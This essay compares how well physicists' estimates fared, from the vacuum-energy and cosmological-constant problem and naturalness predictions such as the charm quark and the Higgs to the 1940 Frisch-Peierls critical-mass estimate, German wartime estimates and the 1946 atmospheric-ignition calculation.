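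A calculation can be useful even when its later approximations fail. Enrico Fermi's early theory of the weak force gave good answers in the first approximation and infinite ones after that. Physicists later found that the theory left out a particle, the W boson. Because its mass is about 80 GeV, the terms that caused the infinite answers are negligible at low energies. Nothing comparable makes the vacuum energy calculation usable, because it gives infinite answers in every approximation, including the first.

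Koberinski's second objection also counts against Bianchi and Rovelli, who would use the measured value of the vacuum energy as an input, as physicists do with the electron's charge. Koberinski argues that vacuum energy can't serve as an input because each new approximation undoes the previous fit. One could presumably refit the value each time, but the fit would then have no stable meaning, and unlike the electron's charge, it doesn't help particle physicists calculate anything else.

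### Retuning at every scale

Burgess accepts that renormalisation can absorb the vacuum contributions in principle, but a physicist can do this only once, and there are many equally good places to do it.

Physicists use different effective theories for different ranges of energy. Far below the electron's mass, they can leave out the effects of short-lived electron–positron pairs. Above it they have to include them. Each theory has its own constant, and the two are related by

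V_low = V_high + C m_e^4

where m_e is the electron's mass and C is a number that physicists can calculate. V_low has to match the observed density, which is again 1 in these units. The electron term is about 10^30 in size, so V_high must also be about 10^30, with the opposite sign, and the two must cancel to better than 30 decimal places. Moving up past the heavier particles makes it worse. For the Z boson, Burgess's rough figures imply a cancellation to about 54 places.

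This conflicts with naturalness, the expectation that a small measured parameter doesn't result from huge contributions that happen to cancel. Burgess uses a fairly precise version, called technical naturalness, which requires a reason why the parameter is small in the theory that applies at high energies and a reason why it stays small down to the energies where people measure it.

Atoms and nuclei show how gaps between scales in nature normally arise. An atom is about 100,000 times wider than its nucleus. In a theory of quarks, this is because electromagnetism is weak, which gives a factor of about 100, and because the electron's mass is small compared with the energy scale of the strong force, which gives about 1,000. The explanation is much the same in a theory of protons and neutrons, and no large numbers cancel in either theory. Burgess knows of no other gap between scales that needs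 the kind of cancellation the cosmological constant does.

One can resist this conclusion because nobody has measured V_high. It is a number in a theorist's description, so nobody has observed two huge quantities cancelling. Burgess agrees that an exact cancellation is logically consistent. Some coincidences also have no deep explanation, and Burgess gives the example of the Sun and the Moon, which look almost the same size from Earth. Their apparent sizes match only to within a few per cent, though, and a cancellation to thirty decimal places is hard to attribute to luck.

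The electroweak transition also makes it hard to dismiss the cancellation as a matter of how we choose to describe the vacuum, because if the standard account is right, the vacuum energy really dropped during that transition.

### How much naturalness can prove

Physicists can't justify putting the chance of such a cancellation at one in 10^30, as Koberinski, Falck and Smeenk (2023) explain in *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant*. Calculating a probability requires some account of how the cosmological constant got its value and which other values it could have had. Physicists have one universe and no such account. The idea that constants of nature tend to be close to 1 isn't reliable either, since the one that sets the strength of electromagnetism is about 1/137.

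The better argument for naturalness is that physics at very different scales is usually independent. For example, physicists can calculate an atom's energy levels without knowing much about the inside of its nucleus. In 1975 Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved a theorem showing how the effects of very heavy particles drop out of low-energy physics. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) points out that the theorem applies to quantum fields on a fixed spacetime. Vacuum energy matters only when spacetime responds to it, so the theorem doesn't cover the cosmological constant. Physicists therefore had less reason to rely on naturalness for the cosmological constant, its largest violation, than for any other quantity.

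That weakens Burgess's argument but does not refute it. The electron's contribution comes from energies where quantum field theory and general relativity both work well on their own. Nobody has found where combining them in this way goes wrong, although there is no proof that it is valid. *Running vacuum and H^4-inflation* (2025), which works with quantum fields in curved spacetime, still describes the adjustment that the m^4 terms require as "extremely unreasonable". It remains largely a matter of judgement how strange the cancellation is.

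### Weinberg's estimate from the existence of galaxies

Another theoretical estimate of the cosmological constant did far better. In 1987, Weinberg ignored where vacuum energy comes from and estimated how much of it a universe could have and still contain observers.

Galaxies form when gravity pulls slightly dense regions of matter together. As space expands and matter thins out, vacuum energy eventually dominates and the clumping stops. A universe with galaxies must have formed them before then. *Cosmology and Gravitation* (2015) gives the resulting limit as

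ρ_Λ < (π^2/3) ρ_0 (1 + z)^3

where ρ_Λ is the vacuum energy density, ρ_0 is the present density of matter and z is the redshift at which galaxies formed. Weinberg took z = 4.5, which gives a limit of about 550 times the density of matter. The observed value is about 3.2 times, so the limit was 2.2 orders of magnitude above it.

In a later talk, *The Cosmological Constant Problems*, Weinberg (2000) used a rougher form of the limit, about 200 times the density of matter. He called it "a big improvement over missing by 120 orders of magnitude, but not good enough". Astronomers with better telescopes then found galaxies at redshifts near 10, which raised the limit to about 4,000, three orders of magnitude above the observed value. The observed value is still within the limit, but the limit is a poor estimate of it. If every positive value up to 550 were equally likely, the chance of seeing 3.2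 or less would be 0.6%, and with a limit of 4,000 it would be 0.08%.

The limit becomes an estimate only if we assume that many regions or universes with different vacuum energies exist, and that most observers live where there are plenty of galaxies. The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin proposed working out what a typical observer would see. Under one model of galaxy formation, *Quantum Cosmology and the Constants of Nature* puts the most probable values of the vacuum energy at up to about 10 times the density of matter.

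Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg (1997), in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, made a fuller calculation, using the fraction of matter that would collapse into large clumps at each value of the vacuum energy as a measure of how many observers there would be. They also assumed that all values are equally likely before one counts observers. This assumption has some justification, because the range that allows galaxies is tiny by the standards of particle physics, and most smooth distributions are nearly flat over a tiny range. They concluded that a value up to three times the density of matter would be reasonably likely. Weinberg later put the chance of a value as low as the observed one at 5% to 12%.

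The 1997 paper came a year before the supernova results, although other evidence already pointed to a value in that range. Weinberg's 1987 argument was bolder, because galaxy counts at the time suggested a vacuum energy too small for the argument to explain, and for a while it seemed to be failing.

Koberinski and colleagues still don't think it was a prediction. They think the argument established a plausible constraint, that the constant must be below some maximum since galaxies exist. This constraint doesn't depend on other universes or on anything special about observers. It showed that the large value from particle physics conflicted with the known existence of galaxies. The argument supports a particular value below the maximum only if one also assumes the many universes and the probabilities, and Koberinski and colleagues find no independent evidence for either.

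They add that finding the constant in the permitted range doesn't confirm that many universes exist, since something else might have put it there. This goes a little too far. Rival explanations remain possible after any successful test, but passing a test that a theory could have failed is still some evidence for it.

Their doubts about the other assumptions are more serious. In Weinberg's version of the calculation, the limit is proportional to the cube of the size of the density ripples in the early universe. If ripples ten times larger are possible somewhere, galaxies can form there with 1,000 times as much vacuum energy. The estimate works well only if the vacuum energy varies and most other quantities don't. *Naturalness* (2022) calls this a loophole, but says the argument's apparent success sets a high standard for rival explanations.

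Even without these extra assumptions, the plain limit was far more informative than the vacuum calculation. It relied on how vacuum energy affects galaxies, which physicists understand fairly well, and didn't require knowing what produces that energy.

### What failed

If the bare constant is zero, quantum field theory and general relativity together make a definite prediction, which fails by 55 orders of magnitude when calculated without a cutoff. *Quantum Spacetime, Quantum Gravity and Gravitized Quantum Theory* (2026) compares this to the stability of atoms before quantum physics. Classical physics predicted that electrons circling a nucleus would lose their energy and fall in, and it took a new theory to explain why they don't. The comparison may turn out to be right, but classical physics had no free constant that could be adjusted to make atoms stable. Physicists have no evidence that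 the bare constant is zero.

Another possibility is that physicists were wrong about where the theory stops applying. That could account for the 67 orders of magnitude that a Planck cutoff adds, but hardly for the 30 from the electron, which arise at low energies. Koberinski places the limit between differences in energy and the total energy of empty space, rather than at a particular energy. Particle experiments, including those on the electron's magnetism, had tested only the differences. If the total lies outside the theory's scope, the theory made no prediction and the size of the miss is undefined.

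The calculation may also be right and the cancellation real. In that case neither theory has failed, and the 30 or 55 orders of magnitude measure how closely the large numbers cancel. The mistake was relying on a rule of thumb that such large numbers don't cancel, which no theorem supported in this case.

The evidence doesn't show whether the mismatch comes from a previously unnoticed limit or an unexplained cancellation. Experiments might eventually help. Burgess argues that any successful solution must change how the electron's vacuum energy gravitates at low energies, where physicists can look for side effects in the laboratory, but no one has yet found a convincing proposal to test.

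## The same reasoning applied to particle masses

The vacuum energy estimate assumed that huge contributions don't happen to cancel, and physicists have assumed the same about several other quantities. They calculate how much high-energy effects should change a measured quantity. This change usually grows with the cutoff, so they look for the cutoff at which it would be as large as the measured value. If nothing cancels, the theory has to break down below that energy, most likely because of a new particle.

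Giudice's *Naturally Speaking* (2008) puts the cutoff for the vacuum energy at about 0.003 eV, but the theory still works far above that energy, so the vacuum energy fails this test. The method has done better with particle masses.

### Electrons and pions

The energy in an electron's electric field adds to the electron's mass. For a charged sphere of radius r, this energy is roughly α/r, where α is about 1/137 and sets the strength of electromagnetism. Giudice calculates that if the radius were less than 3 × 10^-15 metres, about the size of an atomic nucleus, the field alone would have more energy than the whole electron. That length corresponds to an energy of 70 MeV, so the physics ought to change somewhere below that energy.

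Something does. The positron, the electron's antiparticle, has a mass of 0.5 MeV. In the 1930s Victor Weisskopf showed that when the calculation includes positrons, the terms that grow quickly with the cutoff cancel because of a symmetry. The physicist Nathaniel Craig gives the remainder in *Naturalness* as

δm = (3α/2π) m_e ln(Λ/m_e)

where Λ is the cutoff. Even with Λ at the Planck energy, this is only 18% of the electron's mass.

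Pions are short-lived particles made of a quark and an antiquark. Charged pions are slightly heavier than neutral ones, and the difference between the squares of their masses should be (3α/4π)Λ^2, where Λ is the cutoff energy. The measured difference is (35.5 MeV)^2, which gives a Λ of 850 MeV. The rho meson appears at 770 MeV, and around that energy the pion's internal structure weakens the effect of its electric field.

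Physicists already knew about the positron and the rho meson when they worked out that the masses made sense, so neither case was a prediction. *Implications of the Higgs Boson and the LHC for the MSSM* (2013) still counts the pion as a natural system but acknowledges that nobody predicted the rho's mass this way.

### The charm quark

The method's best result concerns the neutral kaon, a particle that can turn into its own antiparticle through the weak force. This produces two versions of the kaon, whose masses differ by only 7 parts in 10^15. With the three quarks that physicists knew about in the 1960s, the calculated difference is

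ΔM/M = (G_F^2 f_K^2 sin^2 θ / 6π^2) Λ^2

Here G_F = 1.17 × 10^-5 GeV^-2 is the strength of the weak force, f_K = 0.114 GeV describes how the kaon's quarks are bound together, and sin θ = 0.22 measures how readily strange quarks turn into up quarks. With these values, the formula gives 1.4 × 10^-15 Λ^2, with Λ in GeV. To match the measured 7 × 10^-15, Λ^2 must be about 4.8, so Λ is about 2.2 GeV, which Giudice rounds to 2.

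Craig uses a different numerical factor and gets about 3 GeV. The discrepancy is small because Λ appears squared, so a factor-of-3 error in the formula changes the inferred energy by a factor of only 1.7. Inferring an energy from a quantity in this way shrinks errors, whereas calculating the vacuum energy from a cutoff magnifies them.

According to Maiani's *The GIM Mechanism* (2013), Boris Ioffe and Evgeny Shabalin had found a limit of about 3 GeV on the cutoff in 1968. Two years later Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Maiani explained the limit with a fourth quark, charm. Each contribution from the up quark is matched by one from the charm quark with the opposite sign. The two would cancel exactly if the quarks had equal masses. Because the masses differ, a remainder is left that depends on the difference between their squares, so the charm quark's mass takes the place of the cutoff.

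Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee did a more careful calculation and sent it to a journal in March 1974. Gaillard (2002), in *Probing New Physics*, recalls that they got 1.5 GeV. They worried that experiments should already have found a particle that light, so they "rounded it off" to 2 GeV. After a reader of the draft objected, they restored 1.5 GeV but added a second calculation, which allowed for the three "colours" of quark and gave the safer value of 2 GeV.

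Eight months later, on 11 November 1974, two teams announced a particle with a mass of 3.1 GeV. It consists of a charm quark and its antiquark, although Rosner (1998) writes in *The Arrival of Charm* that many physicists at first preferred other explanations. The charm quark's own mass is about 1.2 GeV, so the estimate of 1.5 GeV was too high by 0.1 orders of magnitude.

Some of that accuracy was luck. *Kaon and Charm Physics* derives 1.5 GeV from a simplified formula and warns that the accuracy "cannot be taken too seriously". Another calculation from the same year, *K(L) → 2μ, K(L) → 2γ, and quark masses in gauge models* (1974), used different kaon measurements and put charm at about 5 GeV. From one of those decays, Gaillard and Lee could conclude only that the mass was below about 9 GeV. Even 5 GeV is within an order of magnitude of the actual mass.

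Having a particular particle in mind also helped the physicists. They had other reasons to expect charm, including a symmetry between quarks and leptons (the family of particles that includes the electron). They used the kaon calculation to estimate charm's mass, which the symmetry didn't provide. In 1980 Buras hoped to estimate the top quark's mass in the same way (*Addicted to Flavour*, 2026), but he couldn't reuse Gaillard and Lee's formulas. They assume a quark much lighter than the W boson, and physicists already doubted that this was true of the top.

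### The Higgs boson and the LHC

Weisskopf found in 1939 that the cancellation that works for electrons fails for charged particles without spin. The Higgs boson has no spin either, and no symmetry in the Standard Model protects its mass. Quantum corrections contribute κΛ^2 to the square of its mass, where Λ is the cutoff energy and κ is a few hundredths. If the cutoff is the Planck energy, the contributions would have to cancel to one part in 10^32, which Giudice compares to balancing a pencil as long as the solar system on a tip a millimetre wide.

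When Giudice wrote in 2008, nobody had found the Higgs boson, but other measurements suggested that its mass was below 182 GeV. With that limit, the naturalness criterion implied new physics below about 1,000 GeV, within reach of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. For the mass later measured, 125 GeV, the same calculation gives about 550 GeV. Giudice stated in advance that the criterion would fail if the LHC found no new phenomena around 1,000 GeV.

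Many theorists expected supersymmetry, a theory in which every known particle has a heavier partner, and the partners' contributions to the Higgs mass cancel the large ones from known particles. They had already wrongly predicted that LEP2, CERN's previous collider, would find supersymmetry, by assuming that the theory's parameters needed tuning no finer than 10%. By 2008 the surviving models needed tuning to a few per cent.

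The LHC found the Higgs boson but none of the expected partners. *The Dawn of the Post-Naturalness Era* (Giudice, 2017) reports that by the summer of 2017 the lower mass limits in the simplest models were about 2,000 GeV for the gluon's partner and up to 1,000 GeV for the top quark's partner. The physicist Guido Altarelli had told a colleague in 2003 that the LHC would find nothing except the Higgs.

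The miss in energy is small so far, perhaps a factor of a few. But it shows a weakness in the method: nobody can say exactly how much cancellation is too much. If experimenters don't find the particles, theorists can always accept a bit more tuning and expect them at slightly higher energies.

The table also includes a case from Gaillard. Fermi's theory of the weak force stops making sense at around 300 GeV, which was a reason to build the collider that found the W and Z bosons in 1983. By then physicists already had a better theory that included both particles.

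| Quantity | New physics expected below | What experimenters found | Argument made in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron mass | 70 MeV | Positron, 0.5 MeV | No |
| Pion mass difference | 850 MeV | Rho meson, 770 MeV | No |
| Kaon mass difference | 2 to 3 GeV | Charm quark, 1.2 GeV | Yes |
| Weak force in Fermi's theory | 300 GeV | W and Z bosons, 80 and 91 GeV | Yes |
| Higgs mass | 1,000 GeV | No new particles in the predicted range | Yes |
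| Vacuum energy | 0.003 eV | Nothing that removes the problem | No, experiments had long passed this energy |

### Was the inference ever sound?

In *Screams for Explanation*, Hossenfelder (2018) argues that it wasn't. Like Koberinski and colleagues, she objects that nobody can say how probable a close cancellation is. She calls the usual reasoning circular because physicists tend to assume a probability distribution with a width of about 1, and then conclude that numbers near 1 are typical. If they had assumed a width of 10^-14, they would have found differences of 10^-14 typical.

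She knows of only one prediction that came from naturalness, the charm quark, and counts three failures. Two are the cosmological constant and the Higgs mass. The third concerns the strong force, which could treat matter and antimatter differently by an amount θ. A natural value of θ would be around 1, but neutron measurements show that it is below about 10^-10.

Ancient Greek astronomers made a similar mistake. If the Earth moves around the Sun, the stars should appear to shift during the year, unless they are extremely far away. The Greeks put Saturn at 20,000 Earth radii and found it natural to assume that the stars weren't much further. They saw no shift, so they rejected the idea that the Earth moves. Copernicus later accepted that the stars had to be at least 1.5 million Earth radii away. Hossenfelder argues that the Greeks had no basis for calling such distances unlikely, because they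 knew nothing about how far apart stars usually are.

Craig defends naturalness as a strategy for deciding where to look. Physicists can't test every possible theory, and this strategy has pointed them to real particles. If it fails for the Higgs boson, they will have learned that nature works differently there than earlier cases suggested. Craig also warns against giving up on a question because someone answered it badly. In the 1930s Paul Dirac wondered why gravity is so weak between protons, and concluded that it must have been stronger in the past. According to Giudice, that would have made the Sun hot enough to boil the oceans in the Precambrian, when there was already life on Earth. Physicists later used the theory of the strong force to explain why protons are so light, without needing gravity to change.

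Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for several ideas. *Lost in Math?* (2019), a review of Hossenfelder's book on the subject, distinguishes a value that is improbable from one that is sensitive to unknown high-energy physics. Hossenfelder accepts that the Higgs mass is sensitive in this way, which one can show without probabilities. But she rejects the inference that a less sensitive theory is more likely to be true.

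The evidence for that step is thin. The charm quark is a success, but the electron and the pion count for much less because physicists already knew the answers. Fischer (2022), in *Naturalness and the Forward-Looking Justification of Scientific Principles*, suggests that physicists came to trust naturalness partly because it fitted well with the theories it had inspired, such as supersymmetry. Those theories had no experimental support, so they couldn't provide much for naturalness. Hossenfelder goes too far in calling work on these problems a waste of time, since the kaon argument helped physicists estimate the charm quark's mass. But naturalness seems to be a reason to look for something at a given energy, not a good reason to expect it there.

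### Why the electron's magnetism is different

Quantum field theory predicts the electron's magnetism to about one part in 10^12 because that quantity hardly depends on what happens at high energies.

Dirac's theory of the electron gives a magnetic strength of exactly 1 in the usual unit. Particles that briefly appear around the electron change this slightly. In the 1940s Julian Schwinger calculated the largest correction, α/2π, or 0.0011614. Adding this one correction gives 1.0011614, which is within two parts in a million of the measured value, 1.0011597.

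Each further round of corrections carries another factor of α/π, about 1/430. The fifth round includes 12,672 diagrams, each representing one way for the electron to emit and reabsorb particles. Two groups have calculated it independently, according to *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment* (2024). The fifth round changes the result by only a few parts in 10^13.

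In the calculation of the electron's magnetism, the terms that depend on the cutoff appear only as changes to the electron's mass and charge, so renormalisation removes them. The result is finite, and the theory has no spare constant that anyone could adjust to make it match the measured value. In the calculation of the vacuum energy, the terms that depend on the cutoff affect the quantity physicists want to know.

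An undiscovered particle of mass M typically changes the electron's magnetism by no more than about (m_e/M)^2, which is less than 3 parts in 10^13 if M is 1,000 GeV. This is why Schwinger could get so close without knowing about quarks or the Higgs boson. The same particle's contribution to the vacuum energy instead grows as M^4, so heavier particles affect the vacuum energy much more.

The theory's accuracy on magnetism is therefore no guide to its accuracy on vacuum energy, or vice versa, because its reliability depends on which quantity physicists calculate. In these cases, they can tell from the formulas, before any measurement, how much an answer depends on unknown physics.

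## The critical mass of uranium, estimated in 1940

In 1940 two physicists calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, before anyone had enough of it to test the answer. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, it releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, most of these neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share escapes. The critical mass is the amount at which the neutrons released by fission just replace those that are lost. Above this mass, the number of neutrons grows until the uranium blows itself apart.

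Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for an explosion. Early in 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, thought that a bomb would take tons of uranium and that the reaction would die out even then. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) recounts how his colleague Otto Frisch asked about using only the rare lighter isotope, uranium-235. Peierls already had a formula for the critical mass. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) reports that he had published it the previous autumn without putting any numbers into it.

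The calculation takes up a few lines of the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, which the two men wrote for the British government. It starts with the cross-section σ, the target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron. Frisch and Peierls assumed 10 barns (a barn is 10^-24 square centimetres) and supposed that almost every collision causes fission. They took the density of the metal as 15 grams per cubic centimetre, which means n = 3.8 × 10^22 nuclei in each cubic centimetre. The average distance a neutron travels before it hits one is

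L = 1/(nσ) = 2.6 cm

With 2.3 neutrons per fission, Peierls's formula gives a critical radius of 0.8 L, or 2.1 cm. A sphere of that radius is about the size of a golf ball and weighs 600 grams. Frisch and Peierls suggested about 1 kg for a bomb.

*Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Mark Chadwick, 2021) gives the modern value as 46 kg for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235. The 1940 estimate was too low by a factor of 77, a miss of −1.9 orders of magnitude.

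### Where the error came from

The critical radius is proportional to L, and the mass of a sphere grows as the cube of its radius. In the memorandum's calculation, the critical mass therefore depends on the cross-section and the density ρ as

M ∝ 1/(σ^3 ρ^2)

At a fixed density, doubling the cross-section makes the critical mass eight times smaller. The modern fission cross-section is 1.24 barns, so Frisch and Peierls's value was about eight times too high. On its own, that error would make their estimate of the critical mass about 520 times too low, or 2.7 orders of magnitude.

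The actual miss was smaller because other errors partly cancelled this one. With 1.24 barns, the memorandum's method gives about 300 kg. Using the modern density of 18.9 g/cm³ as well reduces this to 190 kg. Most of the remaining difference comes from scattering, which Frisch and Peierls ignored. A neutron that bounces off nuclei without splitting them takes longer to escape and has more chances to cause fission, so a smaller sphere is enough. Frisch and Peierls also assumed slightly too few neutrons per fission.

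Scattering makes the critical mass less sensitive to the fission cross-section than the cube rule suggests, but the mass still depends strongly on it. In November 1941 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences (1941) considered fission cross-sections of 3 barns and 0.5 barns, with the same amount of scattering. The critical mass of a bare sphere was about 26 kg with the larger cross-section and 720 kg with the smaller. A sixfold uncertainty in the cross-section thus made the critical mass uncertain by a factor of nearly 30, compared with 216 under the cube rule.

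In 1940, nobody had yet measured the cross-section of pure uranium-235 for fast neutrons. Mark Chadwick thinks the 10-barn figure came from a Paris measurement on natural uranium, which counted collisions of every kind, including scattering. In *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, Pearson (2024) argues that the choice was "not unreasonable at the time". *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) is more critical, pointing out that 10 barns was twenty times the known value.

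The harsher view seems right about the input. Merle Tuve in Washington had measured fission in natural uranium at energies where most of it had to come from uranium-235. Adjusted for the rarity of uranium-235, his result implies a fission cross-section of about 0.4 barns for that isotope. Tuve's measurement appeared in a 1939 paper by Niels Bohr and John Wheeler that Frisch and Peierls knew.

But Tuve's value would have given them a worse answer, even though it was closer to the true value (too low by a factor of three, while theirs was too high by a factor of eight). In the memorandum's calculation, Tuve's 0.4 barns gives a critical mass of nearly 9 tonnes, and with that result they would have had little reason to write to the government.

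### A wrong number and a right decision

The British government wanted to know whether an aircraft could carry such a bomb. *The atomic bomb* (2026) describes the amount of uranium in the memorandum as small enough for this. The true amount, 46 kg, is about a fifth of the weight of a typical Second World War bomb, which was 500 pounds according to Reed. An aircraft could therefore have carried either amount, even with a heavy casing and firing mechanism.

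A numerical error is the difference between an estimate and the true value. A decision error occurs when the two fall on opposite sides of the threshold for acting differently. Suppose, for illustration, that a bomb would have been impractical if it needed more than a tonne of uranium-235. The true critical mass is 1.3 orders of magnitude below that threshold, so an estimate would cause a decision error only if it were too high by more than 1.3 orders. Frisch and Peierls's estimate was too low by 1.9 orders. An equally large error in the other direction would have given about 3.5 tonnes and led to the wrong decision.

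So the decision was partly lucky, and it is weak evidence for the accuracy of the method. An estimate that is far too low favors going ahead whatever the true critical mass is. If the true value had been 10 tonnes, the same memorandum would have encouraged people to work on a useless weapon.

At first, though, the government committed to very little. The memorandum led to the MAUD committee, a group of scientists who investigated the idea. One member, James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, noticed that 10 barns was far above Tuve's result and started new measurements in Liverpool with Frisch's help. By the summer of 1941 the committee had a "most likely" estimate of 9 kg for the critical mass and a "pessimistic" one of 43 kg.

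Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how the MAUD report changed the direction of the American effort by predicting a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, in about two years. The National Academy of Sciences committee then estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kg of uranium-235, assuming a surrounding shell that reflects neutrons back. It considered the question of the exact amount within that range "not one of major importance", because a larger bomb would also do more damage. Both committees supported going ahead even though the upper ends of their ranges were near or above the true value. This is good evidence that the correct number wouldn't have changed the decision.

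The number mattered more for other decisions. The suggested 1 kg sphere could not have exploded. Frisch and Peierls also estimated that 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of nearly pure uranium-235 a day. At that rate, 1 kg would take ten days and 46 kg would take 15 months.

The Academy's committee expected to spend at most $100 million on a separation plant. The United States could afford the complex it built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but the cost was about $1.2 billion, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026).

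### The German estimates

Germany's uranium project began in September 1939, six months before the memorandum, with Werner Heisenberg as its leading theorist. A report to the German Army Ordnance Office in February 1942 put the critical mass between 10 and 100 kg. This range contains the true value and was much better than Britain's first estimate. The report doesn't say who produced the estimate, but Meyer and Schwarz agree with the historian Mark Walker that it must have come from Heisenberg (*The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present to the German Military*, 2015). In June 1942 Heisenberg reportedly told a field marshal that a bomb able to destroy a large city would be about as big as a pineapple.

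On 6 August 1945 the British were holding Heisenberg and nine other German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recording them. When news of Hiroshima arrived, Heisenberg refused to believe that the Americans had tons of pure uranium-235. The chemist Otto Hahn objected that Heisenberg used to tell him 50 kg would be enough.

Later that evening Heisenberg explained his reasoning to Hahn. If each fission produces two neutrons, 80 doublings turn one neutron into about 10^24. Each neutron travels about 6 cm between collisions. A path of 80 steps in random directions typically ends about √80 × 6 = 54 cm from where it started, so Heisenberg took 54 cm as the radius of the bomb. He put the mass at about a ton, although a uranium sphere of that size would weigh about 13 tonnes.

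This calculation gives far too much uranium because it is based on keeping neutrons inside for all 80 steps. A chain reaction can lose many neutrons and still grow, as long as fission produces more than escape. Eight days later, Heisenberg presented a correct theory in a lecture to the other prisoners, with a radius of 6.2 cm, which corresponds to about 19 kg.

| Date | Estimate | Mass of uranium-235 | Miss against 46 kg, in orders of magnitude |
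|---|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg | −1.9 |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD committee, "most likely" | 9 kg | −0.7 |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD committee, "pessimistic" | 43 kg | less than 0.1 |
| February 1942 | Report to German Army Ordnance | 10 to 100 kg | true value inside the range |
| February 1942 | Breit and Oppenheimer, United States | 5 kg | −1.0 |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer, Los Alamos | 60 kg | +0.1 |
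| August 1945 | Heisenberg's 54 cm sphere | 13 tonnes | +2.5 |

(Even the good estimates need some care. Mark Chadwick found that Oppenheimer's inputs actually give 77 kg in his own formula, and that errors in the early Los Alamos inputs partly cancelled.)

Historians disagree about what Heisenberg believed during the war. In *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record* (1999), Paul Lawrence Rose argues that Heisenberg had calculated a critical mass of tons and that the Farm Hall transcripts prove it. Thomas Powers, writing in The New York Review of Books, also thinks Heisenberg told officials the critical mass was about two tons, but doubts that this was a simple mistake. In his book, Powers concludes that Heisenberg deliberately killed the project. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein disagreed with both in a letter to the same magazine, and wrote that Heisenberg first used the random-path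 method at Farm Hall.

Rose's case depends on linking the Farm Hall calculation to a report that Heisenberg wrote in 1939 and 1940. Meyer and Schwarz show that Rose misread a ratio in that report, which deals with reactors and contains no calculation of a bomb's critical mass. Their own theory is hard to believe. They think Heisenberg knew that the critical mass was on the order of kilograms and concealed this at Farm Hall, because he suspected hidden microphones and wanted to bargain with German knowledge. But a month earlier he had laughed at the idea of microphones, and by the time he described the 54 cm sphere he knew that the Americans had a working bomb.

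Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, gives a simpler explanation: Heisenberg had only ever made a rough estimate, and by 1945 he had forgotten it. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* reports that the physicist Hans Bethe also thought Heisenberg never bothered to calculate the critical mass during the war. This explanation fits the evidence best, though Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* warns that the transcripts are incomplete and survive mostly in English translation.

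An inflated critical mass probably didn't stop the German project, since the Army received a reasonable figure in the report that reviewed the work. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, explain that from December 1941 the Army wanted results within about nine months. Separating enough uranium-235 would have taken years and a huge industrial effort. German factories couldn't have produced even the correct critical mass during the war. Popp and colleagues think a few plutonium bombs might just have been possible if Germany had started by mid-1940.

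They attach more importance to the lack of a German equivalent to the memorandum. Walker holds that the German scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had, but Popp and colleagues disagree, because nobody in the project worked out how a bomb would function. Popp and de Klerk found that the 1942 report's short chapter on a uranium explosive cited no secret research. The German range was more accurate than Frisch and Peierls's 600 grams, but it gave officials little to act on. Frisch and Peierls had written down their assumptions, so James Chadwick could see which one to doubt and then measure it.

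## Hazards calculated before an experiment

Frisch and Peierls were wrong about the critical mass by a factor of 77, but other physicists had time to measure the cross-section before anyone built a bomb. Nobody can check a calculation by running the experiment when the experiment itself might cause a disaster.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could start nuclear fusion in the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb started this fusion, the energy might heat the surrounding air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, and so on around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to Michigan to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview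 in which Hans Bethe recalls doing his own calculation at the time and finding the idea "just incredibly unlikely".

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, Trinity. They asked whether fusion in very hot air could release energy faster than the air loses it. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that the reaction they considered most important turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. It releases up to 17.7 MeV. The energy gained per nitrogen nucleus per second is

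gain = ½ n ⟨σv⟩ Q

where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre (4 × 10^19), σ is the cross-section for fusion, v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and Q is the energy from one reaction. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds at a given temperature. The half is there because each reaction uses two nuclei.

Nuclei in the hot region of the air pass some of their energy to electrons, which emit it as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.

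Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the energy loss divided by the energy gain the "safety factor". Burning can spread only if this factor falls below 1. It is in the thousands at lower temperatures but shrinks as the air gets hotter, reaching about 1.6 at 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees), where each nucleus gains about 1.3 MeV per microsecond and loses about 2.1.

A factor of 1.6 is only 0.2 orders of magnitude, but the margin is safer than it would be if the inputs were best guesses, because they were deliberately pessimistic. The least certain input was the cross-section for nitrogen, which nobody had measured. The three physicists used the geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns, as if every collision led to fusion. They also assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV. Frisch and Peierls also used a cross-section that was too high, which made their bomb look easier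 to build than it was. In the ignition calculation, a cross-section that is too high exaggerates the danger, so correcting it only strengthens the conclusion.

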